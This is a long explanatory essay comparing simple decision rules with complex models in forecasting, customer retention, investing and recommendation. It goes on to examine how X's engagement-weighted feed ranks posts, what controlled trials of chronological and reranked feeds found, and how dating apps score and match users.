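"Same as last week" is also less suited to sudden change than Gigerenzer's account suggests. If admissions double from one week to the next, the rule predicts half the true number, and it stays a week behind until the rise stops. Complex models also fail at these moments. In one week of November 2022, the ranges in CDC's combined forecast that should have contained the outcome 95 percent of the time contained it 29 percent of the time. Over the whole season, though, they contained it 81 percent of the time,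 compared with 74 percent for the baseline's ranges.

That combined forecast is itself rather simple, because CDC takes the median of the submitted models' forecasts. It came second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23, and it beat 27 of 28 models in 2023–24. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* tests whether weighting models by their recent accuracy would improve on the median. It finds that most of the weighted versions did better for individual states in 2023–24, but by 6 percent at most. Nationally, the best one gained 9 percent. This resembles tallying, in which equal weights lose little accuracy, except that here the items combined are elaborate models.

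Machine learning has caught up with the older methods in this contest. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (2026), a preprint on ten seasons, found that statistical models generally did better than machine learning before the pandemic, and that no type has had a consistent lead since. Combined forecasts were the strongest overall. Influpaint, for example, adapts image-generating AI to treat a flu season as a picture and fill in the missing weeks. Its developers report in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* that it ranked ninth of 17 in 2022–23 and that a later version was among the top models in 2024–25. Mathis and colleagues scored it at 1.05 in its first season, slightly worse than a forecast that repeats last week's number.

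Other forecasting contests show a similar shift. In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon found that simple methods predicted 111 time series better than complex ones. Katsikopoulos and colleagues count the later Makridakis competitions as further support for simple methods, including the fourth, which used 100,000 series. But Ben Taieb and Taylor cite the fourth competition in favor of complex models, because its top entries trained one model on many series at once. A flu forecaster can do the same by pooling data from all fifty states.

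Older economic forecasts give some support to the stable-world principle. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a 1998 book by William Sherden, who found that economists beat simple rules at forecasting very stable quantities, such as government spending. Simple rules did better for volatile quantities, such as interest rates, and the two were about equal for economic growth, whose stability lies in between.

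### Which customers will come back

A shop that sends offers to former customers wastes money on those who have left for good. To avoid this, managers at an airline and a clothing company told the marketing researchers Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim, they counted a customer as active if she had bought something in the last nine months and as lapsed otherwise. In 2008 the researchers tested this *hiatus heuristic* against a statistical model that uses each customer's purchase history to estimate her chance of returning.

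According to a summary by Katsikopoulos and colleagues, the rule misjudged 23 percent of the airline's customers and the model 27 percent. For the clothing company, the figures were 17 and 25 percent, and at an online CD shop the two tied. They also cite a 2018 study, co-written by Gigerenzer, of 60 data sets about events that may or may not recur, including purchases, hospital stays and terrorist attacks. In that study, the hiatus heuristic beat random forests and logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting yes/no outcomes.

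The rule ignores how much and how often a customer bought, but it still depends on information. The managers' nine-month threshold came from experience with thousands of customers, whereas the statistical model had to estimate its parameters from the first half of one data set. A new company without such managers would first have to find the threshold. The result is still striking, because the managers had reduced what they knew to a single number that a clerk could apply, and the model's calculations could not make up for its lack of that knowledge.

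### Small samples

Most of the evidence for take-the-best and tallying comes from comparisons like the one between two cities in the previous section. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein used such comparisons to test both rules against regression on 20 data sets, with subjects ranging from school drop-out rates to house prices. On the cases used for fitting, regression chose correctly 77 percent of the time and take-the-best 75 percent. On new cases, take-the-best was right 71 percent of the time, tallying 69 percent and regression 68 percent. Parpart and colleagues later used the same data sets to test their priors.

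Şimşek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, repeated the comparison with 63 data sets from subjects including medicine, sport and ecology. The data sets ranged from 13 to 601 objects, and one covered all 29 islands of the Galápagos. They trained each method on half of the objects and tested it on all pairs from the other half.

| Method | What it uses | Share of correct choices |
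|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | all cues, fitted weights | 0.747 |
| Decision tree | a fitted sequence of questions | 0.746 |
| Take-the-best | the first cue that tells the two apart | 0.743 |
| Single cue | always the same cue | 0.734 |
| Tallying | all cues, equal weights | 0.725 |

Simple rules have lost the lead they had in 1999, but the difference between them and complex models is now much smaller. Someone who looked only at the best cue would make about 13 more mistakes in a thousand choices than someone who ran the regression. That hardly matters for picking a hotel, but a hospital that makes the same choice thousands of times a year would want the regression.

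Take-the-best also did well against the more laborious variant that Gigerenzer and Brighton had tried in artificial environments. In 35 of the 63 real data sets, take-the-best was better at some sample sizes and never worse. The same was true of the variant in only four. There was no difference in 22, and in the remaining two, the better method changed as the sample grew.

The ranking of the methods changes when there is very little data to learn from. Şimşek and Buckmann also trained the methods on one pair of objects at a time, and tallying was usually the most accurate when they had seen only a few pairs. To use tallying, a person needs to learn only which way each cue points. Take-the-best also requires ranking the cues, and regression requires a weight for each one.

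Their formulas show how quickly the first of these can be learned. Suppose that a visitor to a strange town wonders whether a long queue at a food stall is a sign of good food or of slow service. In truth, the stall with the longer queue is the better one in a share *p* of all pairs. She tries both stalls in *n* pairs and then goes by whichever direction was right more often. If *e* is the probability that she has found the right direction, she will choose correctly the next time with probability

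*p* · *e* + (1 − *p*) · (1 − *e*)

With *p* = 0.8, she has a 68 percent chance of choosing the better stall after one pair, 74 percent after three and 77 percent after five, with a maximum of 80. One pair gives her 85 percent of that maximum. Şimşek and Buckmann prove that this share is at least 83 percent for every cue, assuming that the pairs are independent and the stalls in each pair differ. Tallying later falls behind regression because further experience cannot improve the visitor's tally once she knows the directions, whereas regression keeps improving.

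### A network trained on millions of invented tables

Logistic regression and a single decision tree are not strong methods by today's standards. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), published in Nature, presents TabPFN, a neural network for tables with up to 10,000 rows. Its developers trained it in advance on millions of artificial data sets. Given a table with some entries missing from one column, it fills them in. In tests on tables of this size, TabPFN beat all earlier methods by a wide margin. When predicting categories, such as yes or no, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning.

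TabPFN is a practical version of the Bayesian reply in the previous section, with a prior learned from the artificial tables. It makes the argument that small samples favour simple rules much weaker, at least for anyone who can run the network.

It is less clear how much people gain from such tools on the smallest tables. Knauer, Grimm and Rodner (2024), in *PMLBmini*, compared an older version of TabPFN and three other advanced systems with logistic regression on 44 data sets of at most 500 rows. The regression had a mild penalty on large weights, like the ridge regression described earlier. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random positive case, such as a sick patient, above a random negative one. Regression came within 3 percent of the best advanced system on 55 percent of the data sets, but matched or beat it on only 16 percent.

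Knauer and colleagues stress the first number, but the second means that on most data sets at least one of the four advanced systems was ahead. A user, however, would have to choose one of the four before knowing which would do best. TabPFN had a significantly better average rank than regression, but its developers had used 45 percent of these data sets while designing it. Without those, too few remained to show a significant difference between any of the methods. The newer TabPFN is a different and stronger model, so these results no longer describe the best available. They do show how easily a system can look better than it is when it is tested on data sets used in its design.

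### Dividing savings equally

A person investing savings in several funds can divide the money equally, a rule economists call 1/*N*. The textbook alternative, for which Harry Markowitz received a Nobel Prize, calculates the mix with the best trade-off between return and risk. For 25 funds, this requires an expected return and a measure of fluctuation for each fund, plus a measure of how the two funds in each of the 300 possible pairs move together. All 350 numbers have to be estimated from past prices.

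Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, 2009) tested 14 models for dividing money among investments on seven sets of investment data. None was consistently better than equal division on return relative to risk. Using figures typical of the US stock market, they also calculated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of price history for 25 assets, and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50, before it could be expected to do better than equal division.

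Equal division is perhaps the best case for a simple rule in everyday life, since returns are very noisy and a saver can apply the rule without help. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in 2010 that the optimised portfolios had failed because researchers estimated expected returns from short stretches of recent prices. When they used plausible long-run assumptions instead, optimised portfolios usually beat equal division. As with TabPFN, the complex method did better with a better prior. Equal division also doesn't specify which funds to divide the money among, so a saver who is offered nine technology funds and one bond fund will put 90 percent into technology if she follows the rule exactly.

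### Recommending films and jokes

Researchers have also compared simple and complex methods for predicting what someone will like. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach, 2019) examined 18 neural recommenders presented at leading conferences. The researchers could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Comparatively simple methods often beat six of those seven. One such method, *nearest neighbours*, recommends what people with the most similar past choices liked. The seventh beat the simple methods, but a well-tuned linear model without a neural network sometimes did better.

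Many of the original papers had compared a carefully tuned new model with badly tuned old ones, which partly explains the apparent progress. This is weaker evidence about the recommenders of large platforms, which have far more data than the public collections used in research and can test on live users. Nearest neighbours is also simple only for engineers. A viewer cannot search millions of histories for ones like her own, so the method gives her no more control than a neural network would.

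One rule of this kind that she can use herself is to pick what most people like. In *Social Learning Strategies for Matters of Taste*, Pantelis Analytis, Daniel Barkoczi and Stefan Herzog (2018) compared this rule with copying similar people, using simulations on a large collection of joke ratings. People who had rated few jokes did better by picking what most people liked, while those with more experience did better by relying mainly on people with similar taste.

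The reason is again a shortage of data. Suppose that people like or dislike jokes at random. Out of 1,000 strangers, about 125 will agree with a newcomer on her first three jokes by pure chance, and their opinions of other jokes are useless to her. The chance that a given stranger agrees with her on 20 jokes is about one in a million. People with unusual taste should switch earlier from following the crowd to following people whose taste matches theirs. Jokes are an easy case because only the listener chooses. Choosing a partner also depends on the other person's choice, so none of this carries over directly.

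### A checklist for elections

Katsikopoulos and colleagues count the historian Allan Lichtman's "Keys to the White House" among the successes of tallying. The keys are 13 statements about the country and the candidates, for example that the economy is not in recession. If six or more are false, Lichtman predicts that the party holding the presidency will lose. He derived the list from the elections of 1860 to 1980 and has not changed it since 1984. In 2016 he predicted that Donald Trump would win, when polls and statistical models favoured Hillary Clinton. According to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, he had by then been right about every election since 1984.

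In 2024 Lichtman predicted that Kamala Harris would win, and she lost. In 2000 the keys pointed to Al Gore, who won the popular vote but not the presidency, and in 2016 to Trump, who won the presidency but not the popular vote. No single definition of winning makes both of those predictions correct. Whether winning means the popular vote or the presidency, the keys were right in nine of the eleven elections from 1984 to 2024.

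Nine out of eleven is a good score but weak evidence of the checklist's accuracy, because a method that was right only 70 percent of the time would do at least this well in almost a third of such series. One miss is also too little to refute the checklist, and with one election every four years, it will be a long time before anyone knows how good it is. The polls and models that failed in 2016 are hard to judge for the same reason, though their probabilities and state forecasts provide more to check.

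### Explicit rules and gut feelings

Two of Lichtman's keys depend on whether a candidate is charismatic. Adding up the keys is mechanical, but someone has to judge the charisma, and honest people can disagree about it. The checklist therefore combines an explicit rule with gut feeling, two things that are often confused in the debate about simple rules. Even if intuitions are often unconscious heuristics, as Gigerenzer holds, the tests in this section scored explicit rules, and the success of those rules does not automatically extend to intuition.

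The evidence on intuition is separate and much more extensive. William Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, combined 136 studies in which experts and formulas predicted the same things about people, such as a diagnosis or a student's later grades. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and the experts in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two were about equal. Experience did not close the gap, and the experts did relatively worse when they could use an interview.

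Formulas, even a tally on a sheet of paper, avoid the scatter that Kahneman objected to in human judgements. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who started this line of research in the 1950s, allowed for one kind of exception to following them. A formula may correctly predict that a professor goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. However, people tend to see such exceptions too often, and then overruling the formula does more harm than good.

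People can still use intuition to choose a rule. The airline managers knew from experience that nine months was about the right threshold, and the rule worked because somebody then applied it to every customer in the same way. A person looking for a flat can do the same by writing down five things that matter to her before the first viewing, then counting how many each flat has. If she drops the count because one kitchen felt right, she is relying on the kind of judgement that did worse than the formulas.

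## How an app decides what to show and whose goal it serves

When someone compares flats by counting how many of her five criteria each one meets, she has chosen the criteria herself. A social media feed also adds up points for each item, but the company that runs it decides what earns points and how many. The feed can therefore predict a user's behaviour accurately and still show her many things she would rather not have seen.

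### From 400 million posts to one screen

People on X, formerly Twitter, write roughly 400 million posts a day, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, but each user reads only a few hundred. X's ranking is unusually easy to examine because the company published parts of its code in 2023 and again in 2026. In January 2026, its owner, Elon Musk, promised to repeat the release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).

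X's software puts together the default feed, "For You", in four steps:

1. *Gathering candidates.* It collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and searches the rest of the platform for others that might interest her.
2. *Predicting responses.* For each candidate, a neural network estimates the probability that she will like it, reply to it, repost it, stop to read it, block its author and so on.
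3. *Combining the predictions.* The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Unwelcome responses, such as blocking and reporting, have negative weights.
4. *Re-ranking.* It lowers the scores of further posts by the same author and adjusts those of posts from accounts she doesn't follow. It then removes posts that fail safety checks and surplus branches of the same conversation.

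The first three steps follow xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the documentation of the January 2026 code, and the newsletter Explained Without Fluff lists the adjustments in the fourth. In the version of May 2026, the network predicts 19 kinds of response, according to dicemanorama, a website that explains the code. For a post with predicted probabilities *p* and weights *w*, the third step is

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

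This looks like the weighted sum of cues that a regression uses to compare cities. But a regression's weights can be checked against the cities' actual populations, while no fact could settle whether a reply should count 27 times as much as a like or half as much. The probabilities are forecasts about the user, and the weights reflect what the company wants from her.

X's engineers write in the May 2026 documentation, quoted in Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, that they have removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". But the company still chooses the weights.

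### Scoring two posts by hand

The May 2026 release of X's algorithm leaves out the values of the weights, according to Glitchwire's *X open sources its algorithm again*, so a worked example has to use the ones Twitter published in 2023. If a repost counts 1, a like counted 0.5 and a reply that the author answered counted 75, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP). Reporting the post counted about −369, according to Hello AI. For an ordinary reply, CSMaP gives 27 reposts, while *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives up to 27 likes, or 13.5 reposts. The example uses 13.5.

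Suppose a woman who cycles to work sees two posts in an app. Post A, by someone she follows, describes a quiet new route. Post B, by a stranger, argues that the city should ban bicycles. If asked afterwards, she would say she was glad to see A and could have done without B.

| Response | Weight | Probability for A | Points for A | Probability for B | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
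| Repost | 1 | 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.06 | 0.810 |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | 0.002 | 0.150 | 0.005 | 0.375 |
| Report | −369 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | −0.369 |
| **Score** | | | **0.415** | | **0.831** |

B's score is twice A's, so B comes first, even if every prediction is exactly right. The woman is six times as likely to reply to B because it annoys her, and the formula counts an angry reply the same as a friendly one. If every welcome response had a weight of 1 and a report had a weight of −1, much as in tallying, A would come first, with a score of 0.242 to B's 0.084.

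The large penalty for reports doesn't help her much. A would come first only if the probability of her reporting B were above about 0.0021, and people seldom report a post just for wasting their time. The software also predicts whether she will mark a post as "not interested". According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, that prediction had a high negative weight in 2023. She can influence the ranking somewhat by using the button, but the software learns mostly from behaviour she never meant as an instruction.

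An app can have innocent reasons for giving replies a high weight. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the reactions that Epstein and colleagues recorded, so they would hardly affect the order if they had the same weight as likes. A reply also plausibly shows more interest than a like, though not necessarily more approval.

### Why a click is a poor sign of what a person wants

*Engagement* means measured behaviour such as clicks, replies and viewing time. Companies that rank content by engagement treat what people do as evidence of what they want, which economists call *revealed preference*. *Stated preference* is what people say they want when asked. Ranking by clicks is a concern mainly because the two can differ.

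In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model users who make choices in the moment that are inconsistent with what they actually want. The platform in the model tries to make its users as well off as possible, but it can observe only their engagement.

A much simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how this can go wrong. A man opens a video app to watch one clip, which is worth 10 points to him. After each clip, there is some probability that he watches another on impulse. Each extra clip subtracts 1 point because he would rather be asleep.

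| Probability of watching another | Average clips per visit | Average value of the visit to him |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | −9 |

Suppose the company makes the clips steadily more tempting. The man watches more of them, so an engineer who sees only that number would think the app was improving, but he gets less out of each visit. In the last row he would be better off not opening the app at all, and once he notices that, he may delete it. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, long sessions can be worth very little to users, and engagement can rise steadily until users suddenly quit.

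More engagement is sometimes good for the user. If each extra clip added 1 point for the man instead of taking 1 away, a visit with ten clips would be worth 19 points, yet the company's records would look the same. In the model, too, some changes in content that increase engagement make people happier, while others make them less happy. The company would have to ask users, or watch whether they come back months later, to tell which kind of change it has made.

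Epstein and colleagues looked for this gap on X. In autumn 2024 they asked 715 American users about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring for others. They then compared users' own values with those in posts from accounts they followed, and with those in the posts that the For You feed favoured among them. They used a correlation, which is 1 if two rankings of the values are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they tend to run in opposite directions. The correlation with users' own values was 0.30 for posts from followed accounts and −0.15 for the feed's preferences.

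Among both Democrats and Republicans, likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well (correlations between 0.22 and 0.41), but replies barely matched them (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). This fits the cyclist's case, in which the app gave the most weight to the type of response that least reflected what she wanted. However, these reactions came from only 149 participants, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test. In a second study, they found the mismatch again for Democrats (−0.20) but very slight agreement for Republicans (0.04).

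### Advertising and unpredictable rewards

Most social media companies earn money by showing advertisements, and people who stay longer see more of them. In his interview with Behavioral Scientist, Gigerenzer says that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gets 97 percent of its revenue this way. He compares this to a coffeehouse that gives away coffee and drives all the others out of business, while microphones on the tables record the guests and salespeople keep interrupting them with personalised offers. He would like people to pay for social media instead.

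A paid subscription would remove the ads and most of the reason for tracking users. The company would still care how much time people spend on the app, because subscribers who rarely use a service tend to cancel it. But once people have paid, the company earns nothing extra from another hour of their time, so it has less incentive to keep them there.

Advertising doesn't necessarily reward keeping people on an app for as long as possible on a given day, because someone who deletes the app sees no more advertisements. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed that many platforms survey users with questions such as "How interested are you in this post?", predict the answers for other posts and use those predictions to rank posts. The experts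 also agreed that this can make users more likely to stay with the platform. The paper adds that engagement still dominates the rankings.

Gigerenzer also holds that platforms recommend increasingly extreme videos because these keep people watching. The evidence on YouTube that Milli and colleagues review is less clear. Users often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so their own demand may account for some of the viewing.

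Gigerenzer explains why people keep checking their phones by drawing on the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained animals with rewards. Animals that got food only occasionally and unpredictably kept pressing a lever for longer after the food stopped than animals that got it every time. Gigerenzer argues that likes and friendly comments work the same way because they come occasionally and unexpectedly, and that people would stop caring if they came every time.

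The animal findings are solid, but he cites no experiment on social media in the interview. A good test would change when people receive likes but not how many, for example by holding back some users' likes and delivering them together each evening. The feed trials described below changed which posts people saw, so they can't show whether he is right. Some found that ranking increases use, but a more interesting feed would do that too. Email and time-ordered feeds also bring good news at unpredictable moments, so if conditioning explains the habit, removing ranking would not end it.

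His figure that people follow a recommendation for about 75 percent of the YouTube videos they watch also remains unconfirmed. Only YouTube has the full viewing records, and the share depends on whether one counts videos or viewing time. If a viewer searches for two half-hour lectures and then watches six recommended clips of five minutes each, recommendations account for 75 percent of her videos but only a third of her viewing time. The share also depends on whether a clip that started automatically counts the same as one she picked from a list.

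### What happens when people switch to time order

The obvious alternative to a ranked feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. This rule is a heuristic in the strict sense, because it ignores everything about a post except who wrote it and when.

Milli and colleagues asked users whether they preferred Twitter's ranked feed or a chronological one. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets of their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

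Readers rated tweets from the ranked feed 0.06 standard deviations higher than tweets from the time-ordered feed, where a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked feed would get a higher rating than a random one from the time-ordered feed about 52 times out of 100. They rated political tweets from the ranked feed 0.18 lower, which comes to about 45 times out of 100. Tweets in the ranked feed also expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). Readers felt angrier after reading them, but also slightly happier (0.12).

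Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person rated highest out of the twenty or so. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Giving people what they say they want may therefore narrow what they see. The study examined each feed at a single moment and did not change anyone's feed. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

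During the 2020 US election campaign, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a time-ordered feed for three months and compared them with users who kept the ranked feed. Those with the time-ordered feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. They also saw more political content (up 15.2 percent on Facebook) and more content from untrustworthy sources (up 68.8 percent on Facebook). On Facebook, they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. The change did not significantly affect users' political knowledge, hostility towards the other party or other key attitudes on either platform.

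Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, give a reason to think that ranking can affect people's opinions. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 active X users in the United States to use a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or time-ordered, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the time-ordered feed beforehand, so the researchers could study switches in both directions.

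Among people who started with the chronological feed, 82 percent of those who switched to the ranked feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 percent of those who stayed. The answers of those who switched on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Among people who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one, engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, and political attitudes did not change. Neither switch had a significant effect on party loyalty, hostility between the parties or wellbeing.

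Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference partly by whom people follow. Of the users who stayed in time order, 8.0 percent followed at least one conservative account, compared with 11.7 percent of those who moved to the ranked feed. A user can switch back to time order within seconds, but she still follows the accounts the ranked feed led her to, so she doesn't get back the feed she would have had. The figures on followed accounts come from only 556 people, and the shift in attitudes from about 1,200. All of them had avoided the default before the trial, so they may respond to ranking differently from other users.

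*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates the effects of a time-ordered feed without running a trial. In this analysis, time order lowers engagement on average but raises it in about a third of the months. It also spreads people's attention more evenly over the accounts they already follow.

### Changing what the ranking rewards

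Other researchers have kept the ranking but changed what it favours. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran a ten-day trial with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2024). A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and a browser extension moved them up for some participants and down for others. People with the less hostile feed spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. The reranking changed participants' feelings about the two parties by about two points on a 100-point scale.

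This suggests that platforms benefit from showing hostile posts, but a larger trial makes that less clear. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' own ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two of these moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of the two also moved down insults and outrage. The other three added news from credible sources, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or posts that contradicted political stereotypes.

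Across the five alternative rankings, daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X, so X's own ranking did not keep these people on the site for as long as possible. The gap between how participants felt about their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. The alternatives had no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. The trial covered only desktop computers, although people mostly use social media on their phones, and it left out everyone who removed the extension within a week.

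Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline was largest with the added news and the posts that contradicted stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suspect that both may have pushed out posts that people valued. The researchers' aim of reducing hostility is a decent one, but individual users had not chosen it, so replacing a company's goal with this one does not by itself make a feed serve the person who reads it.

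### The platforms' case for prediction

Showing posts in time order is not neutral, because it favours recent posts and accounts that post often. Suppose a woman follows 500 accounts that each post four times a day, spread evenly over the day, and she has time to read 200 of the 2,000 posts. If she opens the app once a day, in the evening, she sees only the last 2.4 hours of posts and misses a cousin's wedding announcement from that morning. A ranked feed can put the announcement at the top.

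The trials partly support this case. Facebook users whose feeds were in time order saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and Twitter users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall. Neither Gauthier's trial nor Stray's found that ranking affects wellbeing. Platforms can also point out that most people stay with the ranked feed, as 76 percent of Gauthier's participants did before the trial, but the ranked feed is the default, which weakens this evidence.

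Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers may predict behaviour badly and that people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Someone who says they want long reports on foreign policy may never read one. Apps also record plenty of clicks, but few users ever fill in a survey.

These are good reasons to predict something, but they don't show that the app should predict replies. The same software could estimate the probability that the cyclist would later say a post had been worth her time, and add it to the score with its own weight. Suppose this probability is 0.6 for the quiet route and 0.1 for the call to ban bicycles. With a weight of 1, the route scores 1.015 and the ban 0.931, so the route comes first. With a weight of 0.5, the ban still comes first, by 0.881 to 0.715. The order changes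 at a weight of about 0.83, and the company chooses whether to set the weight above or below that.

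## Whether dating algorithms can predict who suits whom

Unlike a social media feed, which has to predict how one person will respond to a post, a dating app has to predict how two people will respond to each other, because both must agree to a match. Many dating companies have gone further and claimed that their software can predict which two people will be happy together.

### How dating software ranks people

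The oldest method is the questionnaire. Some sites, such as eHarmony in its early years, mainly looked for people with similar personalities and values. OkCupid, which has long explained its formula publicly, asks users for their own answers, the answers they would accept from a partner, and how much each question matters. If a man's answers meet 90 percent of a woman's weighted requirements and hers meet 40 percent of his, their score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, apart from a correction for unanswered questions. A good match in one direction therefore doesn't fully make up for a poor match in the other.

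Other apps learn from swipes. The nearest-neighbours method used to recommend films can also recommend profiles. Tinder said in 2019 that it had stopped using an Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess that rises when highly rated people like a profile. It said it now relied on likes, rejections and how active people were.

Software can also score mutual interest. Suppose a woman has a 50 percent chance of liking Paul, who has a 2 percent chance of liking her back. She has a 20 percent chance of liking Omar, who has a 30 percent chance of liking her. A ranking based only on her interest puts Paul first. Multiplying the two probabilities for each man gives a 1 percent chance of a match with Paul and a 6 percent chance with Omar.

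*Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) compares several such methods on data from a Japanese dating platform and from a speed-dating experiment. The method that produced the most expected matches differed between the two datasets. The matches were simulated, so the comparison doesn't show whether any of the pairs would have enjoyed meeting.

### Stable matching by hand

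In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a way of pairing two groups so that no two people would both rather have each other than the partners they got. Such a pairing is called *stable*. Take three women and three men who have ranked each other:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Dan | Eli | Finn |
| Bea | Dan | Eli | Finn |
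| Cleo | Eli | Dan | Finn |
| Dan | Cleo | Ana | Bea |
| Eli | Ana | Cleo | Bea |
| Finn | Ana | Bea | Cleo |

The women propose, and each man holds on to the best offer he has had so far:

1. Ana and Bea propose to Dan, and Cleo proposes to Eli. Dan prefers Ana, so he turns Bea down. Eli holds on to Cleo's offer.
2. Bea proposes to Eli, who prefers Cleo and turns her down.
3. Bea proposes to Finn, who has no other offer and accepts.

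Ana is now with Dan, Cleo with Eli and Bea with Finn. Bea would rather have Dan or Eli, but both prefer the partner they have. Dan would rather have Cleo, but she has her first choice.

If the men propose instead, Dan gets Cleo and Eli gets Ana, while Finn, turned down by Ana, again ends up with Bea. This pairing is also stable, but now Dan and Eli have their first choices and Ana and Cleo have their second. The side that proposes always does at least as well as in any other stable pairing, so an engineer who decides which side proposes is favouring that side, and users would have no way of noticing.

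Hinge said in 2018 that it used a version of this procedure for "Most Compatible", a feature that suggests one person a day. The procedure needs complete rankings, which no user supplies, so the app has to estimate them from likes and rejections. If the estimates are wrong, the pairing may be stable under the estimated rankings but not under users' real ones.

Hinge also said that in its tests, members were eight times more likely to go on a date with a "Most Compatible" suggestion than with its other recommendations. Even if that is right, the software may have picked people whom nearly everybody likes, or people who say yes to nearly everybody, rather than pairs who suit each other.

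### What questionnaires predicted about speed dates

Joel, Eastwick and Finkel distinguished between these possibilities in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017). They gave 350 students questionnaires covering more than 100 traits and preferences that earlier research had linked to attraction. One or two weeks later, each student went on four-minute dates with about 12 others and rated their desire for each one from 1 to 9.

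Every rating can be split into parts. Suppose the average rating is 5, Ana gives her dates 6 on average, Dan receives 6.5 on average, and Ana gives Dan an 8. Then

8 = 5 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.5

Ana is easily pleased, which adds 1, and Dan is popular, which adds 1.5. The remaining 0.5 is Ana's particular liking for Dan, which is what people pay a matchmaker to find.

The researchers trained random forests to predict each part from the questionnaires. They also trained a model on the students who dated in 2005 and tested it on those who dated in 2007.

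| Part of the rating | Variation explained | Correlation with actual ratings in the 2007 group |
|---|---|---|
| How much a person desires others | 5 to 18% | 0.19 |
| How much others desire a person | 18 to 27% | 0.26 |
| A man's desire for a particular woman | −5 to 0% | −0.06 |
| A woman's desire for a particular man | −3 to 1% | 0.02 |

A negative percentage means the model did worse than guessing the average for every couple. Even where the model could predict, its accuracy was modest, since a correlation of 0.26 corresponds to about 7 percent of the variation. People who rated themselves as attractive did tend to be more desired.

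Desire for a particular person was the largest of the three parts, at about a third of the variation, so there was plenty to predict. The method could also predict some of it, explaining 16 to 29 percent of this part when the researchers gave it the students' impressions recorded right after each date. The best predictor was a feeling of chemistry, though that is nearly the same as desire. The researchers also created data in which the right combination of traits did produce attraction, and the random forests detected the effect.

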